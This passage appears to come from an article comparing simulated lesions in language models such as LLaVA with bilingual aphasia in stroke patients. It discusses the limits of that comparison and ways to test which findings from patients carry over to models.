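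The review graded the simulations on four criteria: whether researchers had checked predictions on new data, whether different lesions predicted different symptoms, whether the model fitted patients better than a simple baseline, and whether control lesions failed to produce the symptom. None met more than two. The review does not cover most of the experiments described above because its search ended in January 2026.

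### What differs between a model and a patient

Researchers can test a model before they damage it, but doctors rarely have such a baseline for a patient. Yang and colleagues excluded the 17 pictures that the intact LLaVA failed to name, so its later failures on the rest must have come from the damage.

Lesions in a model are also exact and reversible, so researchers can make as many as they like. But the 200,000 damaged versions of LLaVA can't substitute for a large number of patients, because they all came from one model with one training history. To study how language history affects language loss, researchers would need many separately trained models.

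Bilingual people usually learn one language before the other, or at least learn them in different settings, whereas developers usually mix a model's languages throughout training. Ribot's rule, that the earliest language survives best, therefore doesn't apply to most models. Pitres emphasized familiarity, which roughly corresponds to each language's share of the training text. Researchers could separate the effect of order from that of familiarity by training some models on French first and others on English first, with equal amounts of both.

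The brain also changes after it is damaged. The patients in the picture-naming study were tested nearly four years after their strokes on average, so some of their symptoms may reflect years of recovery, therapy and new habits. The models were tested immediately after the damage, before any retraining. Testing patients in the first days after a stroke would remove some of this mismatch, but swelling and poor blood flow would then also affect the results. Alternatively, researchers could train the damaged models further before comparing them with patients who have had time to recover.

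People also seem to have a control system that is at least partly separate from their knowledge of languages, as S.J.'s uncontrolled switching suggests. Standard transformers are not built with such a system. Some neurons influence which language a model uses, but researchers don't know whether those neurons also help it choose between tasks or suppress other unwanted responses. So A.D.'s case suggests which tests to give an ablated model, but not where in the model to look for control.

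### Which lessons carry over

Some findings from patients depend on human biology or experience. Lesion maps are skewed towards the middle cerebral artery because of where human arteries run. The link between unequal loss and learning a language after the age of seven may depend on how children's brains develop, or on how children and adults encounter languages. Neither these findings nor the idea that deep brain structures support a first language gives researchers a reason to expect a particular result in a transformer.

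Other lessons from bilingual aphasia can be applied to language models whether or not the models resemble patients. Unequal starting levels, spare copies and parts that suppress one another can mislead researchers studying any system that has them.

But these general lessons show only that an inference can fail, not how often it fails in a model with billions of weights. Researchers could measure this by training models in which they know where some of the knowledge of a language is, for example by letting only certain neurons learn a set of invented words. They could then check how often ablation identifies those neurons.
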